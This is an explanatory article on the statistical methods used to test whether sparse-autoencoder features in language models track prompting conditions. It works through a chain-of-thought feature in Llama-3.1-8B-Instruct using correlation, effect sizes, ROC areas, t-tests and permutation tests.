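# Testing whether interpretability features track prompting conditions: statistical methods and limits

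## Features, prompting conditions and the score being tested

Interpretability research tries to connect the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output with something a person can name. With large language models, researchers often give the model two kinds of prompt and test whether some internal quantity is higher under the first. For example, they might compare requests for step-by-step reasoning with requests for a bare answer, or text that looks like a test of the model with text that looks like ordinary use. They usually reduce each prompt to a single number, correlate that number with the kind of prompt, and report a p-value. There are several sensible ways to compute the number, and they can give opposite results on the same data.

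### Activations, sparse autoencoders and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per position at each layer. The activations at a given position depend only on the token there and on earlier tokens.

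Single activations are hard to interpret, because each tends to take part in many unrelated computations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite the activations at one position as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. It has two halves. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought*, write the encoder as

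$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and position, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are weights that the SAE learns in training, and $\phi$ is a function that, in the simplest version, turns every negative value into zero. The result $z$ holds one number per feature. The decoder goes back the other way:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

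Training pushes $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ while penalising codes $z$ that use many features or large values. Because of this penalty and the cut-off in $\phi$, most features are exactly zero on most text.

The SAE that He and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is very sparse. The interpretability company Goodfire trained it on layer 19, and its model card gives an average of 91 active features per token. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), which uses the same SAE, gives the total as 65,536. On average, then, about 0.14% of the features are active at each token. If all features were active equally often, each would fire at roughly one token in 720. Some fire more often than others, but a feature's value is still normally zero. The usable total is probably smaller. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, a post on a larger model in the same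 family, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) mention that Goodfire removed about 30% of the 8B SAE's features, some because they concerned harmful content and some because they never fired.

Training assigns each feature an index number but no meaning. "Feature 8629" is an entry in $z$, and the claim that it relates to reasoning is an interpretation that researchers have to argue for.

### The running case

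He and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when the prompt asks for a chain of thought, meaning written intermediate steps before the answer. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems with short numerical answers, and put each question into two templates. The direct template ends with "Give me the answer directly without explanations." The chain-of-thought template has a system message about breaking the question into logical steps, and it follows the question with the words "Let's think step by step", a numbered list of three steps and a fixed form for the final answer.

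The prompting condition is the template a prompt uses, a variable with two values that the experimenter sets. The item is the question inside the template. The same items appear in both conditions, so a difference in activation must come from the templates or from what the model writes in reply, not from one condition having harder questions. Collecting texts with and without reasoning would not rule out that explanation. He and colleagues also compare activation between correct and wrong answers, but there the model's performance determines which items fall in each group, so one group may have harder questions.

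The search for features ran over 1,000 questions from the GSM8K training set. For each feature $k$ the researchers computed its average activation $\mu_k$ under each template and took the difference:

$$\Delta z_k = \mu_k(\text{chain of thought}) - \mu_k(\text{direct})$$

He and colleagues kept the features with the largest differences in either direction, then tested each one by adding it to the model's activations (steering) on training questions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, feature 8629 at layer 19 ranked first. They report that they chose the layer for each model where such features emerged most consistently.

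In an appendix, they then tested this one feature on 200 GSM8K questions. Each answer got an activation score, a single number that summarises the feature's activations over many positions. Here the score was the highest activation in the first 20 generation steps. The point-biserial correlation, an ordinary correlation where one variable has only two values, was r = 0.14 with p = 0.006. They concluded from this that the feature is associated with the model entering a reasoning mode.

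### From many activations to one score

A 150-token prompt and its 200-token answer give 350 activation values for feature 8629, nearly all of them zero, but the correlation is calculated from one number per prompt-answer pair.

One option is to read the feature only at the last token of the prompt. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) argues that this position can serve as a summary because it has had access to the whole sequence before it. Chat models have a further advantage here, since their prompts end with fixed tokens. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) lists the ones that close a Llama-3.1 prompt: a marker for the end of the user's message, a short header that announces the assistant, and a double line break. These are the same whatever the user wrote, so if a feature differs between conditions at the line break, the difference must have come from earlier in the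 prompt. This score misses everything that happens after the prompt, as well as anything in the prompt that leaves no trace at that position.

In He and colleagues' notation, "the first generation step" is the last position of the prompt. They write the activation at step $t$ as a function of the prompt and the tokens generated before $t$. At step 1 no tokens have been generated, so the activation is read at the prompt's final line break, where the model predicts its first token. If a researcher instead reads the feature one position later, at the first generated token, the value depends on which token the model produced. Under direct prompting that token is likely to be a digit or a dollar sign, judging by an example in the paper; in a worked solution it might be "Let". The feature's value could differ between a dollar sign and "Let" for reasons that have little to do with reasoning.

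The other options pool readings over many positions. A mean uses every reading and is a natural choice when texts differ in length. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) first uses sums in an SAE analysis, then repeats it with means for this reason and reaches consistent conclusions. But one strong reading among 200 zeros nearly vanishes in a mean. A maximum keeps that reading, which is why *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) replaces weighted averages with a hard maximum when a small part of a long text carries the signal. However, a maximum ignores all the other readings, so one stray value can decide the score. One compromise is the highest average over any short run of neighbouring tokens, which is among the scores that *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sets out. *Anatomy of Post-Training*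 (2026) separates strength from breadth by computing two scores per feature, the maximum and the share of tokens at which the feature fires at all.

The invented readings below are for one feature and one question. The direct answer is over after three steps, the chain-of-thought answer after eight.

| Template | Step 1 (last prompt token) | Step 2 (first generated token) | Step 3 | Steps 4–8 | Mean | Maximum |
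|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 3 | 0 | none | 1.0 | 3 |
| Chain of thought | 2 | 0 | 4 | all 0 | 0.75 | 4 |

Which prompting condition makes the feature more active depends on the score, even though the model is the same. The feature's activation at the last prompt token and its maximum activation are higher under chain of thought, while its activation at the first generated token and its mean activation are higher under the direct prompt.

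There is no general rule for which score works best. *Measuring Concept Content* compared the usual options for detecting environmental, social and governance themes in text, and found that the last token did best for environmental themes and the maximum did best for social and governance themes. He and colleagues tried means and maxima over the generated answer for their ranking, but found both "consistently less effective" than the first step. They suggest that later tokens dilute a signal that appears early. Choosing a score this way is reasonable for a search, but the score was then partly picked for working well, which matters when the same team later tests the feature.

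### Very large activations at the first position

Pooling over the prompt instead of the answer includes the first token position, which behaves unlike any other. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines the unusually large values that language models produce in a few activations at a few token positions. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounts for about 97% of the variance of the activations. Excluding the first position of each text reduces this to about 3%. The SAE features that represent this direction fire almost exclusively at that first position, where the model places a beginning-of-text marker. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs, but McGrath and colleagues also note that such special tokens often have very large magnitude in the 70B model.

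Information flows only forward through a prompt, and every prompt opens with the same marker, so a feature has the same value at the first position in both conditions. If that value is the largest in the prompt, a maximum always returns it and hides whatever the feature does elsewhere. A mean is worse, because it divides this constant by the length of the prompt. For example, a feature with a value of 60 at the first position and zero everywhere else scores 0.6 on a prompt of 100 tokens and 0.4 on one of 150. The shorter template would score higher on every question, and the p-value would be tiny.

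Dropping the first position before pooling fixes the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, but not in every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan still find 99.7% of the variance along one direction after dropping it. The problem doesn't affect the scores for feature 8629 reported by He and colleagues, because they all come from the last prompt token or later.

### Answer length and the maximum

Their test has a different problem. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, also score texts by the maximum, and one reason they give is that it reduces sensitivity to length. Compared with a sum, which grows each time the same cue comes round again, it does. It doesn't remove the sensitivity, though. Another position in the window can raise a maximum and can never lower it. If a feature fires at any given step with probability $q$, independently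 of the other steps, then the chance of a score above zero after $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{score} > 0) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 1%, the probability is about 3% for three steps and 18% for twenty. A feature unrelated to the prompting condition would therefore look six times as common in the longer answers.

Answer lengths in the running case differ greatly between the two prompting conditions. For this model on GSM8K, He and colleagues report an average of 234 tokens under chain of thought, with a standard deviation of 70, so nearly every such answer fills the 20-step window. Direct answers average 17 tokens, with a standard deviation of 34. Since an answer can't be shorter than one token, a standard deviation twice the mean suggests many very short answers and a few long ones. He and colleagues also mention, in another context, that some direct responses end after about three tokens. If 85%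 of direct answers took 3 tokens and 15% took 96, an invented mixture, the mean would be 17 and the standard deviation 33, close to the reported values. The maximum would then be taken over fewer than 6 steps on average, compared with 20 for chain of thought.

A rough calculation suggests that answer length alone could produce the reported result. He and colleagues give a mean score of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.41 under chain of thought, and 0.01 with 0.13 under the direct prompt. These figures would result if 11 of 200 chain-of-thought answers and 1 of 200 direct answers scored about 1.8 and the rest scored zero. Other patterns also fit, but in all of them most scores are at or near zero. Now assume that the feature fires at random, equally often at every step and under both templates, at the rate that yields 11 in 200 over twenty steps. With the invented lengths above, about 3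 of the 200 direct answers would then score above zero. The reconstructed data have 1, and counts this small are not enough to distinguish 3 from 1.

The assumption that every step is alike is weak, and He and colleagues have evidence against it. They find that the feature's activation peaks early in generation and then decays quickly, and that steering with the feature loses most of its effect after the first step. If all the activity falls in step 1 or 2, a three-token answer captures it despite the short window. This is only a partial reply, because "early" in a plot of a whole answer might mean step 1 or step 6, and a three-token answer doesn't reach step 6. Any such curve for the direct condition is also hard to interpret past about the third step, because only the longer answers remain, and some of those are presumably cases where the model wrote out its working despite the instruction.

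Switching to a mean would not help much. If the signal is confined to the opening steps, the mean shrinks as the answer gets longer, which biases the score against chain of thought instead. This may be part of why means did poorly in the ranking. Restricting the test to direct answers of at least 20 tokens equalises the windows but keeps only untypical answers. A cleaner check is to compare both conditions over the same few steps, say the first three, and see whether the difference remains.

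He and colleagues ranked the features by their activation at step 1 of generation but tested feature 8629 on its maximum over 20 steps, which is a different quantity. At step 1, every answer supplies exactly one reading, whatever its length, and that reading depends only on the prompt. From step 2 onwards, the model is also processing its own output, which is a number under one template and the opening of a worked solution under the other. The reported correlation therefore relates the template to a mixture of how the model processes the prompt and what it has begun to write. The step-1 score was the one to use for testing whether the feature tracks the prompting condition. A researcher interested in reasoning as it unfolds in the answer may well want the wider window, but then has to account for the answers' unequal lengths and different wording.

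## The point-biserial correlation and what its size means

Each prompt has an activation score and a prompting condition, coded 1 for chain of thought and 0 for direct. The point-biserial correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two. Researchers also use it outside language models. *Disentangling Hippocampal Shape Variations* (2024), for example, uses it to measure how closely one latent variable in an autoencoder for hippocampal shape follows a yes-or-no label. The coefficient for feature 8629 is 0.14, and judging whether that is large takes some explanation.

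### From Pearson's formula to a difference in means

Write $x_i$ for the activation score of prompt $i$ and $y_i$ for its condition. Pearson's formula is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Suppose $n_1$ prompts have $y=1$ and $n_0$ have $y=0$, with $n$ prompts in all. The mean of $y$ is then $n_1/n$. Each prompt in the first group lies $n_0/n$ above that mean and each prompt in the second lies $n_1/n$ below it, so

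$$\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2 = n_1\left(\frac{n_0}{n}\right)^2 + n_0\left(\frac{n_1}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n}$$

In the numerator, $\bar{y}$ drops out because the deviations of $x$ sum to zero. Only the prompts with $y=1$ contribute, and they add up to $n_1(\bar{x}_1-\bar{x})$. Since the overall mean is a weighted average of the group means, this equals $\frac{n_1 n_0}{n}(\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_0)$. Finally, write $\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2$ as $n s_n^2$, where $s_n$ is the standard deviation of all the scores together with divisor $n$. Putting the pieces together gives

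$$r = \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_0}{s_n}\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_0}{n^2}}$$

The point-biserial correlation is the difference between the two group means, divided by the overall standard deviation and multiplied by a factor that depends only on the group sizes. The factor is largest, at 0.5, when the groups are the same size.

Many programs compute the standard deviation with divisor $n-1$ instead. The factor then has to be $\sqrt{n_1 n_0/(n(n-1))}$, and $r$ comes out the same. The appendix of He and colleagues pairs the $n-1$ standard deviation with the factor for divisor $n$, so its result is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$. The difference is about 0.1% at 400 scores, which doesn't matter here, but it would be 5% at 10 scores. *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024), which correlates 128 features of German texts with a label for deception,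 has the opposite mismatch. Its formula pairs the factor for $n-1$ with the symbol usually used for the standard deviation with divisor $n$. The error didn't affect the reported correlations, because they were calculated with SciPy, a Python library whose point-biserial function returns the same value as its Pearson function.

### Rebuilding the published value

Feature 8629 has a published mean of 0.10 (standard deviation 0.41) under chain of thought and 0.01 (0.13) under the direct prompt. The reported p-value fits 400 scores rather than 200, so each of the 200 questions was presumably scored once with each prompt template.

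The formula needs the spread of all 400 scores together, which follows from the group figures. With equal groups, the total variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their means:

$$s_n^2 = \frac{0.41^2+0.13^2}{2} + \left(\frac{0.10-0.01}{2}\right)^2 = 0.0925 + 0.0020 = 0.0945$$

The square root is 0.307, and so

$$r = \frac{0.10-0.01}{0.307}\times 0.5 = 0.146$$

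This is slightly above the published 0.14, but the difference could be due to rounding, since the published means and standard deviations are consistent with any correlation from about 0.13 to 0.16.

Cohen's d divides the same difference in means by the pooled standard deviation within the groups. Here that is $\sqrt{0.0925} = 0.304$, which gives d = 0.30. The psychologists McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, set out the conversions in both directions, with $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the shares of cases in each group:

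$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + \dfrac{1}{p_1 p_0}}} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{r}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,p_1 p_0}}$$

Starting from the published 0.14 instead of 0.146, the second formula gives d = 0.28.

The square of $r$ is the share of the variance in scores that the prompting condition explains, here about 2%. Guessing the overall mean for every prompt gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.307. Guessing the mean for each prompt's template group instead reduces the error to 0.304.

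He and colleagues describe the activation as "substantially higher" under chain of thought and the association as strong. The tenfold difference in means gives some support to the claim about activation, but a correlation that improves a guess by 1% is hard to reconcile with a strong association. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rough benchmarks, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. McGrath and Meyer give the matching values of $r$ for equal groups as 0.10, 0.24 and 0.37. Feature 8629 lies between small and medium on either scale.

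Many readers will know higher benchmarks for $r$, with 0.30 as medium and 0.50 as large. According to McGrath and Meyer, Cohen meant those for the biserial correlation, a different coefficient that applies when someone has split a continuous variable in two. NCSS's *Point Biserial and Biserial Correlations*, documentation for a statistics program, gives the example of a researcher who wants to correlate IQ with a test score but knows only who passed. The biserial correlation estimates the correlation between IQ and the full test score, assuming that a normally distributed variable underlies the pass/fail result. *Converting from d to r to z* identifies this sort of ambiguity, in which "r" may refer to either coefficient, as a source of confusion when researchers convert effect sizes.

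With equal groups, the biserial correlation is about 1.25 times the point-biserial, so the value for feature 8629 would rise from 0.146 to 0.18. Using the biserial correlation here would be a mistake, because it assumes that a continuous, normally distributed variable underlies the two groups, and a prompt either uses the chain-of-thought template or doesn't. It might suit a study where raters score texts from 0 to 100 for how much they resemble a test and the researcher then splits the scores at 50. Even then, correlating the activation scores with the original ratings is simpler and doesn't assume a normal distribution.

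### How the split between groups changes r

The factor for group sizes means that the same difference between conditions can produce very different correlations. For d = 0.5, the conversion formula gives:

| Split between conditions | r | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.24 | 5.9% |
| 75/25 | 0.21 | 4.5% |
| 90/10 | 0.15 | 2.2% |
| 98/2 | 0.07 | 0.5% |

McGrath and Meyer use tests for dementia to show that the same d corresponds to a smaller correlation when one group is rarer. A meta-analysis found that patients and healthy people differ on these tests by a very large average d of 1.87. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.68 if half of the people tested have dementia, 0.49 if 10% do, and 0.30 if 3% do (roughly the rate among people over 65). In a teaching example from East Carolina University with 104 cases, d counts as large although $r$ is only 0.19 and explains 3.7% of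 the variance.

Researchers disagree about whether this dependence is a defect. McGrath and Meyer think the answer depends on the purpose. If the aim is prediction, $r$ should reflect the fact that a rare condition is harder to predict. In an experiment with templates, though, the researcher picked the 50/50 split for convenience, and it is unrelated to how often real users ask for step-by-step reasoning. The value of 0.14 describes the experiment, and anyone who wants to use the feature to spot such requests in ordinary traffic would need the split found there.

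The split also matters when comparing correlations within one study. He et al. compare the 0.14 with much weaker correlations between the feature and whether an answer is correct. Under chain of thought, the model gets about 79% of GSM8K questions right, so the correct and incorrect groups are unequal in size. At that split, a d of 0.30 would give an $r$ of 0.12 instead of 0.146. The correction is too small to change their comparison, but it would be much larger for a model that answers 98% of the questions correctly.

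When scores vary equally in both groups, as McGrath and Meyer's formulas assume, d doesn't depend on group sizes. This is why the usual advice is to report d when those sizes are arbitrary. But the scores for feature 8629 vary about three times as much under chain of thought as under the direct prompt. If the means and standard deviations stay as published but 90% of the prompts are direct, the pooled standard deviation drops to 0.18, d rises from 0.30 to 0.50, and $r$ stays at about 0.15. If 90% are chain-of-thought prompts, d falls to 0.23 and $r$ to 0.07. A report of d for this feature should therefore also give the proportion of each prompt.

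### When most scores are zero

Sparse features typically have unequal spread because most of their scores are at or near zero and a few are large. As a result, a mean such as the 0.10 for feature 8629 under chain of thought describes almost none of the answers.

Less sparse scores can be just as skewed. In one model that Ma and colleagues studied, the selected features had a mean activation of 558 on reasoning text and 417 on other text, a difference of about a third. The medians were 144 and 26, a ratio of more than five to one, so the two kinds of text look much more alike by their means than by their medians.

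Consider an invented feature that fires on 10% of chain-of-thought prompts and 1% of direct prompts, always with the same strength. Both variables now have two values, and the correlation between two such variables has its own name, the phi coefficient. With equal groups,

$$\phi = \frac{0.5\,(0.10-0.01)}{\sqrt{0.055 \times 0.945}} = 0.20$$

where 0.055 is the overall firing rate. The condition explains 4% of the variance, which looks feeble. Yet out of every 11 prompts on which the feature fires, 10 are chain-of-thought prompts.

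A second invented feature fires on 99% of chain-of-thought prompts and 90% of direct ones. The difference is again nine percentage points and the overall variance is the same, so phi is also 0.20. But this feature is active nearly all the time, so its firing provides almost no information about the template. The table adds feature 8629, using the earlier reconstruction in which 11 of 200 chain-of-thought answers and 1 of 200 direct answers have a score above zero.

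| Measure | Question | Fires on 10% v. 1% | Fires on 99% v. 90% | Feature 8629 (5.5% v. 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | How much does knowing the condition improve a guess at the score? | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Cohen's d | How far apart are the means, relative to the spread within conditions? | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Area under the ROC curve | How often does a chain-of-thought prompt outscore a direct one, counting ties as half? | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.525 |
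| Firing rate under chain of thought | Is the feature usually active under this condition? | 10% | 99% | 5.5% |
| Share of firings from chain of thought | If the feature is active, which condition is it likely to be? | 91% | 52% | 92% |

The first three measures can't distinguish the two invented features, although the features behave in opposite ways. A paper that claims a feature "tracks" a condition could mean that the feature is usually present under that condition, or that it is rarely present without the condition.

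Some selection rules clearly use the first meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) looks for features that take part in a task regardless of wording. A feature must be active on at least 90% of the examples overall, and must also meet that threshold within at least 90% of the prompt families. Feature 8629 would fail a 90% rule by a wide margin. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) compares features on names that are familiar and unfamiliar to a model. It ranks each feature by its worst separation across several entity types, so a feature that works for only one type doesn't qualify.

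It does much better under the second meaning. McGrath and Meyer repeat a textbook example in which smokers have about 11 times the risk of lung cancer, but the correlation between smoking and lung cancer is only about 0.10 because most smokers never get the disease. That low correlation doesn't mean smoking is harmless. In the reconstruction, feature 8629 also fires 11 times as often under one condition as under the other, though it fires only 12 times in total.

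The share of a feature's firings that come from one condition also depends on the split. If only 5% of prompts used the chain-of-thought template, the first invented feature would still fire on 10% of those prompts and 1% of the rest, but only 34% of its firings would come from chain-of-thought prompts. The two firing rates stay the same when the mix of prompts changes.

The reconstructed firing rate of about 5.5%, or one chain-of-thought answer in 18, assumes that every firing has equal strength, which makes it the lowest rate that fits the published mean and standard deviation. If the strengths followed an exponential distribution, with many weak firings and a few strong ones, the rate would be about 11%, or one answer in 9. It is hard to tell from means and standard deviations which rate is closer. Either rate fits poorly with He and colleagues' reading that the feature marks the model's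 entry into a reasoning mode, since the model nearly always writes out its reasoning under this template.

Sparsity also puts a ceiling on $r$. If a feature fires on a share $q$ of the prompts in one condition and never in the other, then with equal groups

$$r \le \sqrt{\frac{q}{2-q}}$$

At $q$ = 10%, the ceiling is 0.23, even though every firing comes from the right condition. Continuous scores have a ceiling too. In an example from SciPy's documentation, the scores run from 0 to 6, with the three lowest in one group and the four highest in the other. The groups are perfectly separated, but $r$ is 0.87.

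### Ranks, ROC areas and very large scores

The ROC curve in the table treats the activation score as a detector of chain-of-thought prompts. It plots the share of chain-of-thought prompts above each possible threshold against the share of direct prompts above it. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly drawn chain-of-thought prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn direct one, counting ties as half. An uninformative feature has an area of 0.5. For the first invented feature, the chain-of-thought prompt scores higher in 9.9% of pairs, lower in 0.9% and the same in 89.2%, so the area is 0.099 + 0.892/2 = 0.545.

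For sparse features, the area depends mostly on how those ties are counted. The formula that Ma and colleagues print counts only outright wins, so taken literally it would give this feature 0.099, as if it strongly favoured direct prompts. Even with half credit for ties, a feature that fires on a share $q$ of the chain-of-thought prompts can't have an area above $0.5 + q/2$. Ma and colleagues require an area of at least 0.6, so their filter removes every feature that fires on fewer than 20% of the reasoning texts, however rarely it fires elsewhere. That is sensible for finding features that are usually present during reasoning, but finding rare, informative ones would need another filter.

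The Mann-Whitney test is the significance test for this area. It ranks the scores from both conditions together and tests whether one condition's ranks are higher than chance would produce. Its statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the first condition has the higher score, again counting each tie as half. Dividing U by $n_1 n_0$ gives the ROC area. Both the test and the area depend only on the order of the scores, not on their size.

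A single extreme score can sharply lower a correlation even when it increases the difference in means. In the reconstructed scores for feature 8629, changing one of the 11 chain-of-thought firings from 1.8 to 50 raises the feature's mean activation under chain of thought. But $r$ falls from 0.15 to 0.07, because the spread grows by a larger factor than the difference in means. The ROC area hardly changes. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) deals with skewed activations by averaging $\log(1+z)$ instead of $z$. In the altered data, taking logarithms brings $r$ back up to 0.13. The paper also requires a feature to fire on at least 5% of the examples in its target class.

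Ranking by the raw difference in means, as He and colleagues did in their search, has the opposite bias. A feature that fires with strength 20 on an extra 5% of prompts has a difference of 1.0, so it ranks above a feature that fires with strength 1 on an extra 90%, which has a difference of 0.9. The second feature separates the conditions far better, and ranking by d or ROC area would put it first.

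A large ROC area does not show what the feature responds to. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that separates AI-written from human text with an area of 0.82 but fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human texts did.

For scores as sparse as those of feature 8629, the most informative figures are the number of answers in each condition with a score above zero and the size of those scores. The published table has only means and standard deviations, so readers can check the correlation but can't tell how often the feature fires.

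## The significance test, its assumptions and null results

Two groups of 200 activation scores will almost never have exactly the same mean, even if the feature is unrelated to the template. A significance test measures how unusual the observed correlation would be if there were no relationship. For feature 8629, He and colleagues report p = 0.006 for the prompting condition and much larger p-values for answer correctness, and draw a conclusion from each.

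### The t-test behind the p-value

The null hypothesis is that the correlation between condition and score is zero in the population that the questions came from. With a two-valued condition, this is the same as saying that the two population means are equal. The test statistic is

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

If the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold, $t$ follows Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom, which is nearly normal for samples of this size. The two-sided p-value is the share of that distribution lying at least as far from zero as the observed $t$, in either direction.

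This is the ordinary two-sample t-test in another form. The total variation in the scores splits into variation within the groups and variation between them. With $s_p$ for the pooled standard deviation within groups,

$$\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 = (n-2)\,s_p^2 + \frac{n_1 n_0}{n}(\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_0)^2$$

The between-group share of this total is $r^2$, and the within-group share is $1-r^2$. Dividing $r^2$ by $1-r^2$, multiplying by $n-2$ and taking the square root gives

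$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_0}{s_p\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_1}+\dfrac{1}{n_0}}}$$

which is the textbook t-test for two groups with equal variances. SciPy's documentation also describes the two tests as equivalent, although one of its notes gives the degrees of freedom as $n-1$. That must be a slip, because the p-value in its own seven-point example, 0.0117, is the one for $n-2$.

For r = 0.14, 400 scores give t = 2.82 and p = 0.005, while 200 scores give t = 1.99 and p = 0.048. The published p of 0.006 must therefore come from 400 scores, with an unrounded r of about 0.137. The tests for answer correctness each use only one template, and their p-values fit 200 scores. For example, r = -0.06 with n = 200 gives the published p of 0.40.

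### What p = 0.006 means

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption of the model, including the null hypothesis, were correct. Here, if the template made no difference to the average score and the model's other assumptions held, about 6 in every 1,000 samples would give a correlation at least this far from zero. Each sample would contain new questions of the same kind, in the same two templates.

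A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.006 therefore doesn't mean that the null hypothesis has a 0.6% chance of being true, or that there is a 99.4% chance that the feature tracks the condition. Many people with statistical training get this wrong. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this and related errors among students, researchers and even teachers of statistics.

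The p-value doesn't measure effect size either. With 40,000 scores, a correlation of 0.014 would give nearly the same $t$ and p as feature 8629, although the condition would explain only 0.02% of the variance.

Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value doesn't show which assumption failed. The null hypothesis may be false, the scores may depend on one another, or the researchers may have picked the result from many candidates, as they did here after searching thousands of features.

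### Independence, equal variances and normality

Each question supplies two of the 400 scores, so the scores violate the t-test's assumption of independence. The effect of this pairing depends on how similar a question's two scores tend to be.

The assumption of equal variances is false for feature 8629, whose standard deviations are 0.41 and 0.13, so one variance is about ten times the other. This hardly affects the test when the groups are the same size. Welch's t-test, the usual version for unequal variances, estimates the standard error of the difference from each group's own variance. With 200 scores in each group, that estimate equals the pooled one, so $t$ doesn't change. The degrees of freedom fall from 398 to about 239, which changes the p-value only in the fourth decimal place.

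The same spreads would be a serious problem if the groups were unequal in size. With 40 chain-of-thought scores, 360 direct ones, and the published means and standard deviations, the pooled standard error would be 0.030, giving t = 3.0 and p = 0.003. Welch's standard error would be 0.065, giving t = 1.4 and p = 0.18. The pooled standard error would be too small because it is based mostly on the larger, less variable group, while nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller, more variable one.

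The t-test's normality assumption requires only that the difference in means vary roughly normally from sample to sample. A sparse feature's scores are far from normally distributed, but averaging over 200 of them helps meet this requirement. Equal group sizes also help, because if the feature behaves identically under both templates, both means are skewed in the same direction and subtracting one from the other cancels the skew.

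The strength of this reassurance depends more on the number of firings than on the number of scores. The earlier reconstruction of the published figures had 11 firings in 200 chain-of-thought answers and 1 in 200 direct answers, all of equal strength. A test on those data effectively depends on 12 events, and a smooth curve is a rough approximation for so few.

### The permutation test

A permutation test avoids the curve altogether by building the comparison from the data:

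1. Compute $r$ from the real scores and labels.
2. Keep the scores where they are and shuffle the condition labels at random.
3. Compute $r$ again from the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, say 10,000.
5. Count the shuffles where $r$ is at least as far from zero as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,001.

The result is the p-value. Adding 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible ones, so p can never be zero.

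Simulation is unnecessary for the reconstructed scores because counting gives the exact probability that 12 firings would split at least as unevenly as they did. The table also shows what this probability would be if one or two of the firings had come from direct answers instead.

| Firings, chain of thought v. direct | r | p from the t-test | p from permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 v. 1 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
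| 10 v. 2 | 0.12 | 0.019 | 0.036 |
| 9 v. 3 | 0.09 | 0.079 | 0.14 |

The permutation p-values are nearly twice as large as those from the t-test, so the t-test somewhat overstates the evidence for data like these, though not by enough to overturn the result. (The 0.006 in the table matches the published value only by coincidence, because the published value came from a t-test.) It is more worrying that the result depends on so few answers. Moving just two firings, out of 400 scores, leaves little evidence of a difference. The real scores may include more firings, and weaker ones, than these data do.

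Each question has two scores, so the better version of step 2 either swaps the two labels within each question or keeps them, with equal probability. If the 12 firings came from 12 different questions, this version also gives p = 0.006.

Permutation has an assumption of its own. *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains that the test is exact when the null hypothesis is independence, which here means that the scores have the same distribution under both templates. Zero correlation is a weaker condition. A feature that fires with strength 10 on 1% of chain-of-thought prompts and with strength 1 on 10% of direct prompts has a mean of 0.1 under both, so its correlation with the condition is zero, but its scores clearly depend on the template. For such data, shuffling can give the wrong spread. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) reviews a result by the statisticians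 DiCiccio and Romano on how wrong it is. In large samples, the true spread of $r$ under zero correlation is $\tau$ times the spread that shuffling produces, where

$$\tau^2 = \frac{E\left[(x-\mu_x)^2(y-\mu_y)^2\right]}{\sigma_x^2\,\sigma_y^2}$$

With equal groups, every prompt lies 0.5 from the mean of $y$, so $(y-\mu_y)^2$ is constant and cancels, leaving $\tau = 1$. Permutation is then safe in large samples even if the two variances differ. For the 40/360 split above, $\tau$ is about 2.2, the same factor by which the pooled standard error was too small. To correct for this, DiCiccio and Romano divide $r$ by an estimate of $\tau$, both in the real data and in every shuffle. *The robusTest package* (2022) likewise calls the standard t-test for Pearson's $r$ poorly calibrated in general for testing zero correlation, and proposes a corrected statistic.

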